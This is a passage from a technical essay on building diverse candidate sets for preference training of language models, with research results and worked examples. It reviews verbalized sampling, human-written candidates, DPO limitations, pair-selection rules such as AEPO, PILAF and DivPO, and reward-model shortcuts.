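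Troshin and colleagues tested several Qwen3 models on primary-school mathematics problems, which have one correct answer but can be solved in different ways. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 35% of the calculation steps in a set of solutions were distinct with independent sampling, 64% with enumeration and 80% with iterative sampling. Average accuracy stayed at 90% or 91%. Accuracy was less stable for some other models. It fell from 94% to 73% when the 14-billion-parameter model used iterative sampling, and from 89% to 73% when a small reasoning model used enumeration, although some of the losses came from answers that the software couldn't read. The diversity figures for enumeration are also somewhat inflated, because the model returned only two to four solutions on average, and steps are less likely to repeat in a shorter list. The researchers didn't test stories or other open-ended writing.

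Liu and colleagues did test open-ended prompts and found that more variety meant lower quality. The figures below are averages for a model chosen at random, with 50 answers per prompt.

| Request to the model | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two different answers at a time | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All the answers it can think of | 27.8 | 3.7 |

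On a smaller set of prompts, answers in the long lists were also about two-thirds shorter than answers the model wrote one at a time. Quality fell and became more erratic towards the end of a list. A request for two different answers may therefore suit a candidate pair better than a long list, since it adds some variety with little downside. Developers should shuffle a list of any length before raters see it. If later responses tend to be both odder and worse, raters may reject them for being worse, and a reward model may learn to penalize oddness.

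The standard prompt for verbalized sampling, the method of Zhang and colleagues, asks for five responses and also a probability for each. The idea is that a collapsed model answers every request with the most typical output for that request. Asked for one joke, it gives a familiar one, but asked for a probability distribution over jokes, it gives a range of different jokes, which may resemble what it learned before tuning. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o described distributions far better than it sampled from them.

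Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on poems, stories and jokes, using 100 prompts for each and 30 responses per prompt. They measured diversity as one minus the average embedding similarity. Verbalized sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompting. For poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 10.8% after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised the tuned model's diversity to about 30%.

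Those gains are relative to asking for one response at a time, and asking for a plain list achieves some of the same effect. People rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with the following results.

| Task | One at a time | Plain list of five | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

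Asking for a list produced nearly all the improvement for jokes but made no difference for stories, where the improvement came from asking for probabilities. In one printed example, given the opening "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting produced three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's curt email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song. These differ in subject and setting, but all three are still conventional prose narratives.

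Liu and colleagues found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o for up to 200 answers to each of 92 open-ended prompts. A plain request for every possible answer gave a coverage of 26.1% for Llama and 24.8% for GPT-4o. A version of the original verbalized sampling prompt gave 25.5% and 17.5%. The same prompt without the probabilities gave 24.6% and 16.9%, so asking for them added about one percentage point at most, and the wording of the rest of the request mattered more. These results don't directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who asked for five pieces of creative writing at a time, whereas Liu and colleagues wanted as many short answers as possible. Still, asking for probabilities may not beat a well-worded request for different answers.

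The stated probabilities also can't be literal for long texts, because any exact wording of a long text is extremely unlikely. A number such as 0.08 can at best describe how common that kind of story is. Stated probabilities can be informative for simple answers. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the names of US states, their average over ten trials came close to how often the names occur in a large collection of training text, but nobody has shown the same for kinds of story.

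Evidence on quality is mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that both plain lists and standard verbalized sampling lowered quality, though less in larger models. They also report that more elaborate versions, such as asking the model to reason first, could improve it. *Creative Priming* (2026) found a clear loss of quality in recent models. An automatic judge gave GPT-5.4 an average score of 89.7 for ordinary responses and 85.2 for verbalized sampling, and gave the smaller GPT-5-nano 90.6 and 83.2. The paper's own method has a separate model write a short "creative primer" for each request. It produced less variety than verbalized sampling but higher quality than ordinary responses. Combining the two methods gave the best results on every measure that counted both variety and quality, for all four models tested.

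Verbalized sampling's most promising feature for getting unusual responses is that a developer can ask for unlikely ones directly. In one version, the developer tells the model to keep the probability of each response below 0.10. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, diversity rose as this threshold fell. A developer could use this prompt for one bear story and an ordinary request for the other, much as the first turns in Community Alignment pair contrasting responses with a default. The model should then list only a few unusual stories, so that the one chosen isn't also shorter and more carelessly written than the ordinary story.

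## Using human-written responses as candidates

Prompting brings out only what a model can already write, and different models often produce the same ideas. Human writers can contribute different ones. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) includes several endings to the sentence "At a sleepover we ...". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about building pillow forts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about building a blanket fort. The human participant described a game of hide-and-seek in which the players turned into objects. The models' endings are more polished, but a rater choosing among them would mostly be comparing versions of the same idea.

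Human writers can supply responses that models rarely produce, such as a bear story told through incident reports. Raters can compare such a response with another human-written one or with a model's. A person can also edit a model's response, and raters can compare the edited version with the original.

### Human texts ranked by votes

Commissioning text is expensive, so the largest collections use writing that people have already posted and voted on. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), released in 2022, pairs comments that answer the same Reddit post. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the dataset has about 385,000 preferences from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A comment counts as preferred only if it has the higher score and was posted later. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*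 (2024) explains that older comments have had more time to collect votes. The rule removes this advantage, but it also means that the first comment under a post can never be preferred.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. It has 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs, with the test pairs drawn from 2023 onwards. Both stories in a pair needed at least 10 upvotes, their totals had to differ by at least 25%, and the winner, the story with more upvotes, had to be the one posted later. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until winners were as likely to be shorter as longer.

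This filtering mattered more than the amount of data. When Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to timing, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that accounted for timing but were not corrected for length, accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model usually picked the longer story. The best reward model trained on the filtered pairs reached 78%, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge.

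It is less clear whether to include pairs in which one response won by only a few votes. *WorldPM* (2025), which builds pairs from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, reports that the size of the vote gap did not affect reward models' performance. But it tested the models on general benchmarks, and a one-vote gap may be less informative for stories than for answers to technical questions.

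Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs themselves. Winning stories often had a twist or surprising humour (in one, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents through absurd politeness), while many losing stories felt dry or confusing. This is a hopeful sign for unusual writing, because typicality bias should produce the opposite result. But 50 pairs is a small sample, and readers who visit a forum for odd story premises may like surprise more than most people do. The filters also exclude any story with fewer than 10 upvotes, so the data leaves out original stories that hardly anyone opened.

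Training a reward model on human stories only partly prepares it to judge stories by models. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used their reward model to select the best and the worst. Raters chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time, a small difference for stories ranked so far apart. Researchers still use LitBench for both training and testing, as in *EnGRICH* (2026).

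Volunteers can also write responses specifically for comparison. For OpenAssistant, a large, crowdsourced, multilingual dataset (*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024), volunteers wrote replies to the same message and ranked them. This avoids the effects of posting time and popularity, but the data depend on who volunteers.

### Answers to creativity tests

Psychologists have collected human writing with more careful ratings than upvotes. Ismayilzada and colleagues gathered more than 200,000 human answers to creativity tasks, such as finding a new use for a rope. At least two people had rated each answer for creativity. The researchers then made 42,058 pairs of English answers to the same prompt, with ratings at least 5 points apart on a scale from 10 to 50. They used only answers on which all raters agreed, and they acknowledge that this may hide real differences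 of opinion.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,275 highly rated answers, then applied DPO to the pairs. By automatic measures, the resulting model's answers were more novel, varied and surprising than those of GPT-4o and the other commercial models tested. Their own method also multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight based on the preferred answer's novelty, diversity, surprise and quality, in whatever combination the developer chooses. They measure surprise by how improbable the answer is under another language model, so weighting for surprise gives pairs with an unexpected winner more influence on training. In 320 comparisons, people judged the version weighted for novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than every baseline. This test used only four sentence openings and compared only each model's four best answers by automatic scores.

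Stories account for under 4% of the pairs, while about 40% come from tasks about scientific hypotheses, experiments and research questions. This mix may have affected what the models write. In the printed endings to the sleepover sentence, three of the ten models trained on the pairs describe an experiment. Training a model on human-written candidates from a narrow set of tasks can replace one of its habits with another.

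### How human text fares against model text

In the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, the human-written summaries were mostly compared with summaries from weak models. Of the roughly 28,000 comparisons that included a human summary, about 18,000 paired it with one from the two earliest supervised models, and only about 2,300 with one from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, raters preferred the human summary to that of a large supervised model 57% of the time. But they preferred the summaries of a reinforcement-learning policy a tenth of that size to the human ones 61% of the time, and those of a larger reinforcement-learning policy about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. As a policy improves, raters can therefore go from usually preferring the human text to usually preferring the policy's.

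Reused human text can also lose because its author wrote it for a different purpose. When Stiennon and colleagues tested summaries of news articles, raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written highlights. Of 20 cases the researchers examined in which the highlights had lost badly, 13 had highlights that left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article.

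In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) set a much higher standard for the human responses by paying 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and examples. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The expert writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared human and model passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

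The paper reports odds ratios, which divide the odds of readers choosing the model's passage by the odds of their choosing the human one. With only two options, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so a ratio of 0.13 means that readers chose the model's passage about 27% of the time. Converted in this way, the results for writing quality are:

| Readers | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
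|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

With prompted models, experts preferred the human passages and general readers preferred the AI-generated ones, so reward models fitted to the two groups' choices would have learned opposite preferences. General readers also barely agreed with one another on quality, with agreement of 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz by The New York Times in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-generated passages. A developer who pays for expert writing and then asks a general crowd to judge it may get noisy labels that, on average, favour the AI-generated text.

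The models in this study are now old, so newer ones might do better even without fine-tuning. The experts may also share a taste acquired in similar writing programmes. More importantly for candidate sets, the instructions fixed what happened in each passage, so the writers could show skill in style but couldn't choose a completely different story. The main reason to want human candidates is to get such different stories.

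Raters don't seem to reward text just for resembling human writing. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) scored each response by how much fine-tuning a model on human answers raised the response's probability. The scores almost perfectly separated human responses from a model's. But when the researchers compared only responses of similar length, the scores predicted raters' choices at chance or worse on three preference datasets, including SHP.

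Cost limits how much expert writing a developer can use. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $75 per passage, so 10,000 passages would cost $750,000, more than the $500,000 data contract that Lambert calls small. Expert judgments of quality cost $7.50 each, a tenth as much. It therefore makes sense to compare each human text with several model responses, and to commission texts mainly for prompts where the models' answers are all alike.

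### Human edits of model text

Editing takes less work than writing from scratch. Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve summaries with as few changes as possible. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the two reward models scored it higher 79.4% and 82.8% of the time. When an edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, which showed its bias towards longer summaries. The team used these pairs only to test its reward models, but edits could also be useful in training because the two versions differ in little besides the improvement.

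An edited response also tends to remain something the model could plausibly write, because most of the words are still the model's. For the same reason, light editing adds little variety. An editor can remove clichés from a story about a bear and a rabbit, but the subject will stay the same. Turning the story into incident reports would take nearly as much work as writing a new one.

### Why a model may not learn to write the text that raters prefer

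Even after DPO training, a model may almost never write a human response that raters preferred. The DPO loss depends only on how much the preferred response's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since the start of training, not on how likely either response is.

Suppose a person writes the incident reports in 300 tokens, and their log-probability under the reference model is −900. The model's own friendship story is equally long and has a log-probability of −300. On a typical token, this corresponds to a probability of 5% for the human text and 37% for the model's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69, and each of these pairs of changes in log-probability reduces it to 0.007:

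| Change for the human text | Change for the model's text | Final log-probability of the human text |
|---|---|---|
| +50 | 0 | −850 |
| 0 | −50 | −900 |
| −10 | −60 | −910 |

Even in the first case, training raises the probability of a typical token in the human text only from 5.0% to 5.9%. By then the pair has almost no further effect, because its update is only about 1/75 as strong as it was at the start. In the last case, training makes the preferred story less likely than it was before.

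Such falls are common in practice and can be extreme. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a small OLMo model to prefer the answer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, while "Yes" became more likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of preferred responses also fall on test data. Razin and colleagues found that the preferred response's probability tends to fall more when the model represents the two responses similarly. Lightly edited pairs may therefore be riskier for DPO than pairs of a human story and an unrelated model story. But a large difference between the stories doesn't guarantee that the human story becomes likely enough for the model to write it.

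Yuan and colleagues tested DPO on pairs of human-written answers, using two models and two data sources, SHP and StackExchange. In all four combinations, the models learned to favour the preferred answers over the rejected ones, but they assigned lower probability to unseen human answers overall. Even so, the models' own answers became more like human ones in three of the four cases. DPO can therefore learn something about how people write from such pairs, even though its loss doesn't require it.

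### Supervised tuning on the human text first

Supervised fine-tuning addresses the problem directly. Its loss on the human text is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

which falls only if the text itself becomes more likely. Making the friendship story less likely doesn't help unless the freed probability goes to the human text. The fine-tuned model can then serve as the reference model for preference training. In the earlier example of incident reports, starting that stage from 1% instead of one in a million raised their final share from about one in 18,000 to 36%.

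Yuan and colleagues compared this kind of supervised tuning with DPO on pairs that always ranked a human answer above the model's own. Before training, a classifier could tell the models' answers from human ones almost perfectly. DPO made them only slightly or inconsistently harder to distinguish. Supervised tuning had the largest effect, and it also brought the length of the answers and the variation between answers to the same question closer to human levels. The comparison favours supervised tuning, though, because that method used 17,096 answers for one model and 24,371 for the other, while DPO used only 2,000 pairs.

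Chakrabarty and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning on good writing can greatly change a model's prose. An AI detector flagged 97% of passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from models fine-tuned on one author's books. Even expert readers preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the human ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating text with it cost a median of $81 per author, about the price of one commissioned passage. Several such models could supply candidates in distinct styles, although each would be limited by the books it learned from. The researchers also argue that training on authors' works for this purpose should not count as fair use.

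In supervised tuning, a model learns the faults of human text as well as its strengths, so the choice of text matters. Ismayilzada and colleagues selected highly rated answers, but their model with supervised tuning alone still received the lowest quality scores in their main tests. Preference training on the pairs then raised those scores. Preference training can also undo some of what a model has learned from people. When Yuan and colleagues applied DPO to models tuned on human answers, the models' answers became less like human ones in all four cases, even though people had written every response in the training pairs.

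## Choosing which responses from a large pool to show

A developer who draws on base models, several model families and a few human writers can easily collect dozens of responses to one prompt, but raters cannot compare them all. A pool of $n$ responses contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so 65 responses make 2,080. At the $7.50 that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid for an expert judgment, comparing every pair once would cost $15,600 for a single prompt. Picking one pair at random is the simplest way to save money, but if only one of the 65 responses is a set of incident reports, a random pair will include it just 3% of the time.

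### Grouping similar responses

To build a Chinese preference dataset, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had 65 models answer each prompt, then kept five of the responses, which reduced the number of possible pairs from 2,080 to ten. They embedded every response with a language model, Qwen2-7B, and grouped the embeddings into five clusters using k-means, which tries to keep each embedding close to the average of its cluster. They kept the response nearest the average in each cluster, except in the cluster containing GPT-4's response, where they kept that response to make sure every prompt had a good answer.

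The response nearest a cluster's average is the most typical one in that cluster, so an unusual response is usually chosen only if it has a cluster to itself. Suppose a pool contains 60 friendship stories, in two groups of 30 whose centres are 2 units apart, and one response written as a set of incident reports. If k-means has to make two clusters, splitting the friendship stories is the better solution unless the incident reports are at least 7.9 units from the centre of the nearer group. More clusters would help, but ten clusters already give raters 45 pairs to compare.

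Language models judged all the pairs, and the final dataset uses GPT-4's judgments. The only human check covered 300 pairs, on which three doctoral students agreed with GPT-4 79% to 89% of the time and with one another 77% to 80% of the time. Models trained on the dataset did better than models trained on other open datasets, but those datasets also had different prompts and judges, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clustering contributed.

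### Balancing variety against typicality

Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, score whole subsets of a pool. Their method, AEPO, picks the subset $Y$ of $k$ responses that maximises

$$\sum_{y \in Y} m(y) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{k} \sum_{y \in Y} \sum_{\substack{y' \in Y \\ y' \neq y}} u(y,y'), \qquad m(y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \neq y} u(y,y').$$

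Here $u$ is the embedding similarity of two responses, $N$ is the size of the pool, and $m(y)$ measures how much response $y$ resembles the rest of the pool. For a pair, the score is $m(a) + m(b) - \lambda\,u(a,b)$. A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to the difference between the two responses.

Jinnai and Honda treat $m$ as a measure of quality. This makes sense in translation, where independent attempts tend to agree on the right meaning. Among stories, $m$ measures how typical a story is. AEPO therefore scores the incident reports lower because they are unusual, which is also why a developer might want them.

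In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote up to 128 responses per prompt and AEPO chose two. A reward model then labelled the pair, and the researchers trained the Mistral model with DPO. They compared AEPO with labelling every response in a pool and pairing the best with the worst, using fewer prompts so that the number of labels stayed the same. A second reward model compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's and gave these win rates:

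| Selection | General instructions | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 57.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% |
| Best and worst of 4, half the prompts | 58.2% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| Best and worst of 8, a quarter of the prompts | 58.0% | 64.2% | 63.0% |
| AEPO with $\lambda = 1$ | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.1% |
| Best and worst of 128, all prompts (64 times the labels) | 67.3% | 72.4% | 64.9% |

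AEPO helped on two of the three tasks. On helpfulness, it hardly differed from a random pair, and a third reward model rated it slightly worse. With $\lambda = 0$, AEPO picks the two most typical responses. Its win rate on general instructions then fell to 55.3%, below that of random pairs, so some variety was necessary. No human rater took part at any stage.

### Asking about uncertain comparisons

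Active learning selects the comparisons whose results would be most useful for training the model. *CoAct* (2026) describes two common rules. One picks the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable, and the other picks the pairs for which the model's prediction of the winner is least certain.

The case for uncertain pairs follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, show that the information in one comparison is proportional to

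$$p(1-p)\; g\,g^{\top}, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta r(x,a) - \nabla_\theta r(x,b),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the rater prefers $a$, and $g$ is the difference between the two responses' effects on the model's parameters. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.105 when one response wins 88% of the time. But two nearly identical friendship stories also make an even contest, and for them $g$ is close to zero. The most informative pairs are about equally good and different in kind, such as a good friendship story and a good set of incident reports.

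Feng and colleagues apply this idea when generating responses. Half the time, they sample both candidates from the current policy. The rest of the time, they sample one from each of two altered policies, with next-token scores

$$(1+\beta)\,h_\theta - \beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\beta)\,h_\theta + \beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the logits of the policy and the reference model. One version goes further in the direction that training has taken, and the other goes part of the way back. The change is small at their setting of $\beta = 0.1$. If training has cut the probability of incident reports to a tenth, the second version makes them only about 1.26 times as likely as they are now.

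With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PILAF needed about 40% less training and labelling to reach the final reward of ordinary sampling. It also ended closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 25 compared with 35 for ordinary sampling. The comparisons were labelled by a reward model instead of human raters. It chose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which only roughly describes how real raters choose.

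*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the size of a reward difference from uncertainty about which response wins. Suppose the confidence interval for the reward difference between two stories runs from 1 to 5 points. The winner is clear even though the estimate is imprecise. For a second pair, the interval runs from −0.3 to 0.5, which is narrower but leaves the winner unknown. Zhao and Jun's method would ask raters about the second pair, whereas many others would ask about the first.

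Their theory assumes that no two responses are exactly tied. With real readers, near-ties can take a very large number of comparisons to settle. About 100 comparisons are enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split, but a 52% preference takes about 2,400. If readers are divided over incident reports, a rule that selects near-ties could keep collecting judgments without ever finding a winner.

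### How active selection performs in practice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection added little when the policy wrote all the candidates during training. The method tested is called uncertainty-based, but it picked unpredictable prompts and then the response pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters, it did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was preventing some training runs of one small model from collapsing. AI judges supplied all the labels.

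Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own responses are already so informative that random pairs suffice. Alternatively, responses from one tuned model may be too similar for selection to make much difference. *ActiveUltraFeedback* supports the second explanation, since its pool of 30 models produced large differences between selection rules. The gains in the table below are changes in average benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A large Qwen model scored the responses from 1 to 5.

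| Rule for picking the pair | Gain from DPO | Gain as a reward model | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Two responses likely to be best (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
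| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |

Selecting uncertain pairs did worse than random selection for DPO. The rule often selected responses from small, old models because their quality was erratic, so much of the uncertainty it found was noise. Pairs with a large gap in quality worked best, which seems to contradict the theory. The paper's explanation is that labels are more reliable when one response is clearly better than when both are strong.

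Those gains are in general ability, measured on benchmarks for mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and chat. Comparing an excellent response with a terrible one reveals little about taste. The variety that helped was also mostly in skill. Responses from the five largest and five smallest models together worked about as well as responses from all 30, while responses from the 15 largest alone did much worse.

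Active selection may lose any advantage it has when people provide the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on simulated control tasks. With labels from crowdworkers, none of the active methods beat the same method with random selection. Control tasks are very different from stories, but the result is a reason not to rely on simulated raters.

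### Preferring the unusual response after scoring

Another approach scores the whole pool first and then picks a pair in which the better response is also the more unusual one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, introduced this method, known as DivPO. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. Sample $N$ responses from the model and score each with a reward model.
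2. Put every response whose score is within $\rho$ per cent of the top into a "chosen" group, and every response within $\rho$ per cent of the bottom into a "rejected" group. The percentages refer to the range between the highest and lowest scores.
3. Take the most unusual response in the chosen group as the preferred one, and the most common response in the rejected group as the rejected one.
4. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

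At $\rho = 0$ this is the usual pairing of best and worst. A higher $\rho$ lets an unusual response win even if its score is a little lower. If the scores for a prompt span 4 points, $\rho = 10\%$ lets a response win despite scoring 0.4 points lower. That would be just enough to offset the 0.35 points that, by the earlier estimate, a story loses to typicality bias when it is one standard deviation less typical than its rivals.

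Lanchantin and colleagues measured how unusual a response is in three ways: its improbability under the model, the rarity of its words within the group, and another language model's judgement. They first had Llama 3.1 8B invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. On average, 24% of the original model's names, cities and occupations were distinct. The figure fell to 9% after DPO with fresh samples at each step, and rose to 54% after DivPO trained the same way. This task counted all correctly formatted answers as equally good, so it didn't test whether DivPO can identify better responses.

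The next task asked for five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With improbability as the measure and $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO's answers were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of the answers. DivPO's answers contained 58 different words.

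The paper presents the 74.6% as an increase in story diversity, but it comes from these lists of words. When the original Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, 16 stories contained 814 distinct words with DivPO's lists, 15% more than the 708 with DPO's. Reward models or formatting rules measured quality throughout, and no people judged the stories. DivPO also picks the winning response by formula, without a rater in the usual sense, so it teaches a preference for unusual responses whether or not readers share it.

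### When unusual means short

Many measures of diversity depend on length. A common one divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. A 50-word story with 40 different words scores 0.80, while a 200-word story with 120 different words scores 0.60, because longer texts repeat words such as "the" more often. Total improbability has the opposite bias and favors longer texts, since every additional token makes a text less probable.

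In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) applied their own implementation of DivPO to five-sentence stories, using entropy to measure diversity. The preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, so a model trained on such pairs could learn to write less.

Their alternative has a model write a story and then redraft it under instructions designed to make it less predictable. The redraft becomes the preferred response if it meets four conditions:

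- its reward is at least the median for first drafts;
- its reward is higher than its own first draft's;
- it is more diverse than the first draft;
- the two differ in length by no more than five words.

Deshpande and colleagues started with 200,000 drafts and redrafts per model and kept the 3,000 pairs with the greatest increase in diversity. After this selection, the preferred stories were only 1.35 words shorter on average.

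After training on these pairs, 42% of the cities that Llama 3.1 8B generated for invented people were distinct, compared with 33% before training and 31% after DivPO. The stories also varied slightly more in meaning, but their average reward fell from 0.1451 to 0.1405, while DivPO raised it to 0.1495. This method requires the redraft to have a higher reward than the first draft, so it cannot compensate for any typicality bias in the reward model, whereas DivPO can compensate for some.

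Four people, two of whom had worked on the study, compared stories from the different models. They judged the new method's story more diverse than DivPO's in 52% to 73% of pairs, depending on the rater. They were asked only about diversity, so it is unknown whether readers liked the more diverse stories.

### Six stories and the pairs each rule picks

An invented pool of six bear stories shows how much the choice of rule matters. Quality is a reward model's score, and uncertainty is that score's margin of error. The last column gives AEPO's $m(y)$.

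| Story | Quality | Uncertainty | Similarity to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bear befriends a rabbit, well written | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.533 |
| B: bear befriends a fox, well written | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.525 |
| C: bear befriends a hedgehog, clumsily written | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.517 |
| D: bear prepares for winter | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.467 |
| E: campground incident reports | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.358 |
| F: friendship story broken up by stray formatting | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.300 |

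Stories A and B have a similarity of 0.95, A and C have 0.90, and B and C have 0.85. D has a similarity of 0.60 to A, B, C and E, and 0.40 to F. E has a similarity of 0.40 to A, B and C, and F has a similarity of 0.35 to A, B, C and E.

| Rule | Pair |
|---|---|
| Two clusters, keeping the most central story in each | A and D |
| AEPO with $\lambda = 0$ | A and B |
| AEPO with $\lambda = 1$ | A and E |
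| AEPO with $\lambda = 2$ | A and F |
| Closest quality scores | A and B |
| PILAF's information formula, with embedding distance in place of $g$ | B and E |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | C and F |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | A and F |
| DivPO with $\rho = 10\%$ | B preferred to F |
| DivPO with $\rho = 30\%$ | E preferred to C |
| The four conditions of *Diverse, not Short*, if lengths match | E preferred to C |

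Only AEPO with $\lambda = 1$ and the information formula pair the incident reports with a good friendship story for a rater to compare. Clustering groups D, E and F and keeps D, the least odd of the three. AEPO with $\lambda = 2$ pairs A with F, the broken story, because stray formatting makes F's embedding unlike the others. A rater would reject F immediately, and that judgment would provide no information about unusual storytelling. InfoMax wastes its comparison on two bad stories because the reward model's estimate for F is uncertain.

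DivPO at $\rho = 30\%$ favours the incident reports, but they differ from C in polish as well as form, so the model being trained may learn only to write more carefully. The method also depends heavily on the reward model. If the reward model scored F as an experimental story and gave it 2.5 points, DivPO would make F the preferred response. If it gave the incident reports 2.0 instead of 2.6, B would replace them in the chosen group.

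A developer with human raters could combine the rules by removing the clearly bad stories, choosing the two remaining ones that differ most, and letting people decide between them. In this pool, removing everything that scores below 2.1 leaves A, B and E, and the two least similar pairs both include the incident reports. Showing raters some randomly chosen pairs, including responses the filter removed, would still be sensible. Otherwise, a reward model that scores incident reports too low would keep them out of every candidate set, and raters could not correct it.

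## When the source of a response predicts which one is preferred

Two responses from different sources differ in many ways that raters don't care about. One model may use a lot of bullet points, another may open every story with the weather, and a human writer may leave typos. If one source usually wins, a model trained to predict raters' choices can do so by recognising that source's habits, even if those habits didn't influence the raters.

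Suppose developers collect 10,000 comparisons between answers from two models. Model A always uses bullet points and model B never does. Raters prefer A's answer 9,000 times because A gets its facts right more often, and they don't care about the bullets. A reward model that gives $b$ points for bullets and ignores everything else has an average loss of

$$-0.9\,\log \sigma(b) \;-\; 0.1\,\log \sigma(-b),$$

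which is lowest at $b = \ln 9$, or about 2.2 points. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.33, and the reward model predicts 90% of the choices without checking a single fact.

A real reward model would also detect some differences in accuracy. Suppose its estimate of which answer is more accurate matches the rater's choice 80% of the time, whichever model wrote the winner. The best prediction then gives 2.2 points for bullets and 1.4 for apparent accuracy. Even when B's answer looks more accurate, the reward model gives A's answer a 69% chance of winning. That forecast is correct for these 10,000 pairs, but it fails once the policy writes its own answers, some with bullets and some without, because bullets are then no longer a sign of accuracy. At $\beta = 0.5$, the bonus for bullets would by itself raise the share of the policy's answers that use them from 50% to 99%.

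If the reward model could judge accuracy perfectly, the bullets would add nothing to its predictions. The model is therefore most likely to rely on the shortcut for qualities that are hard to detect, such as whether an odd form suits a story.

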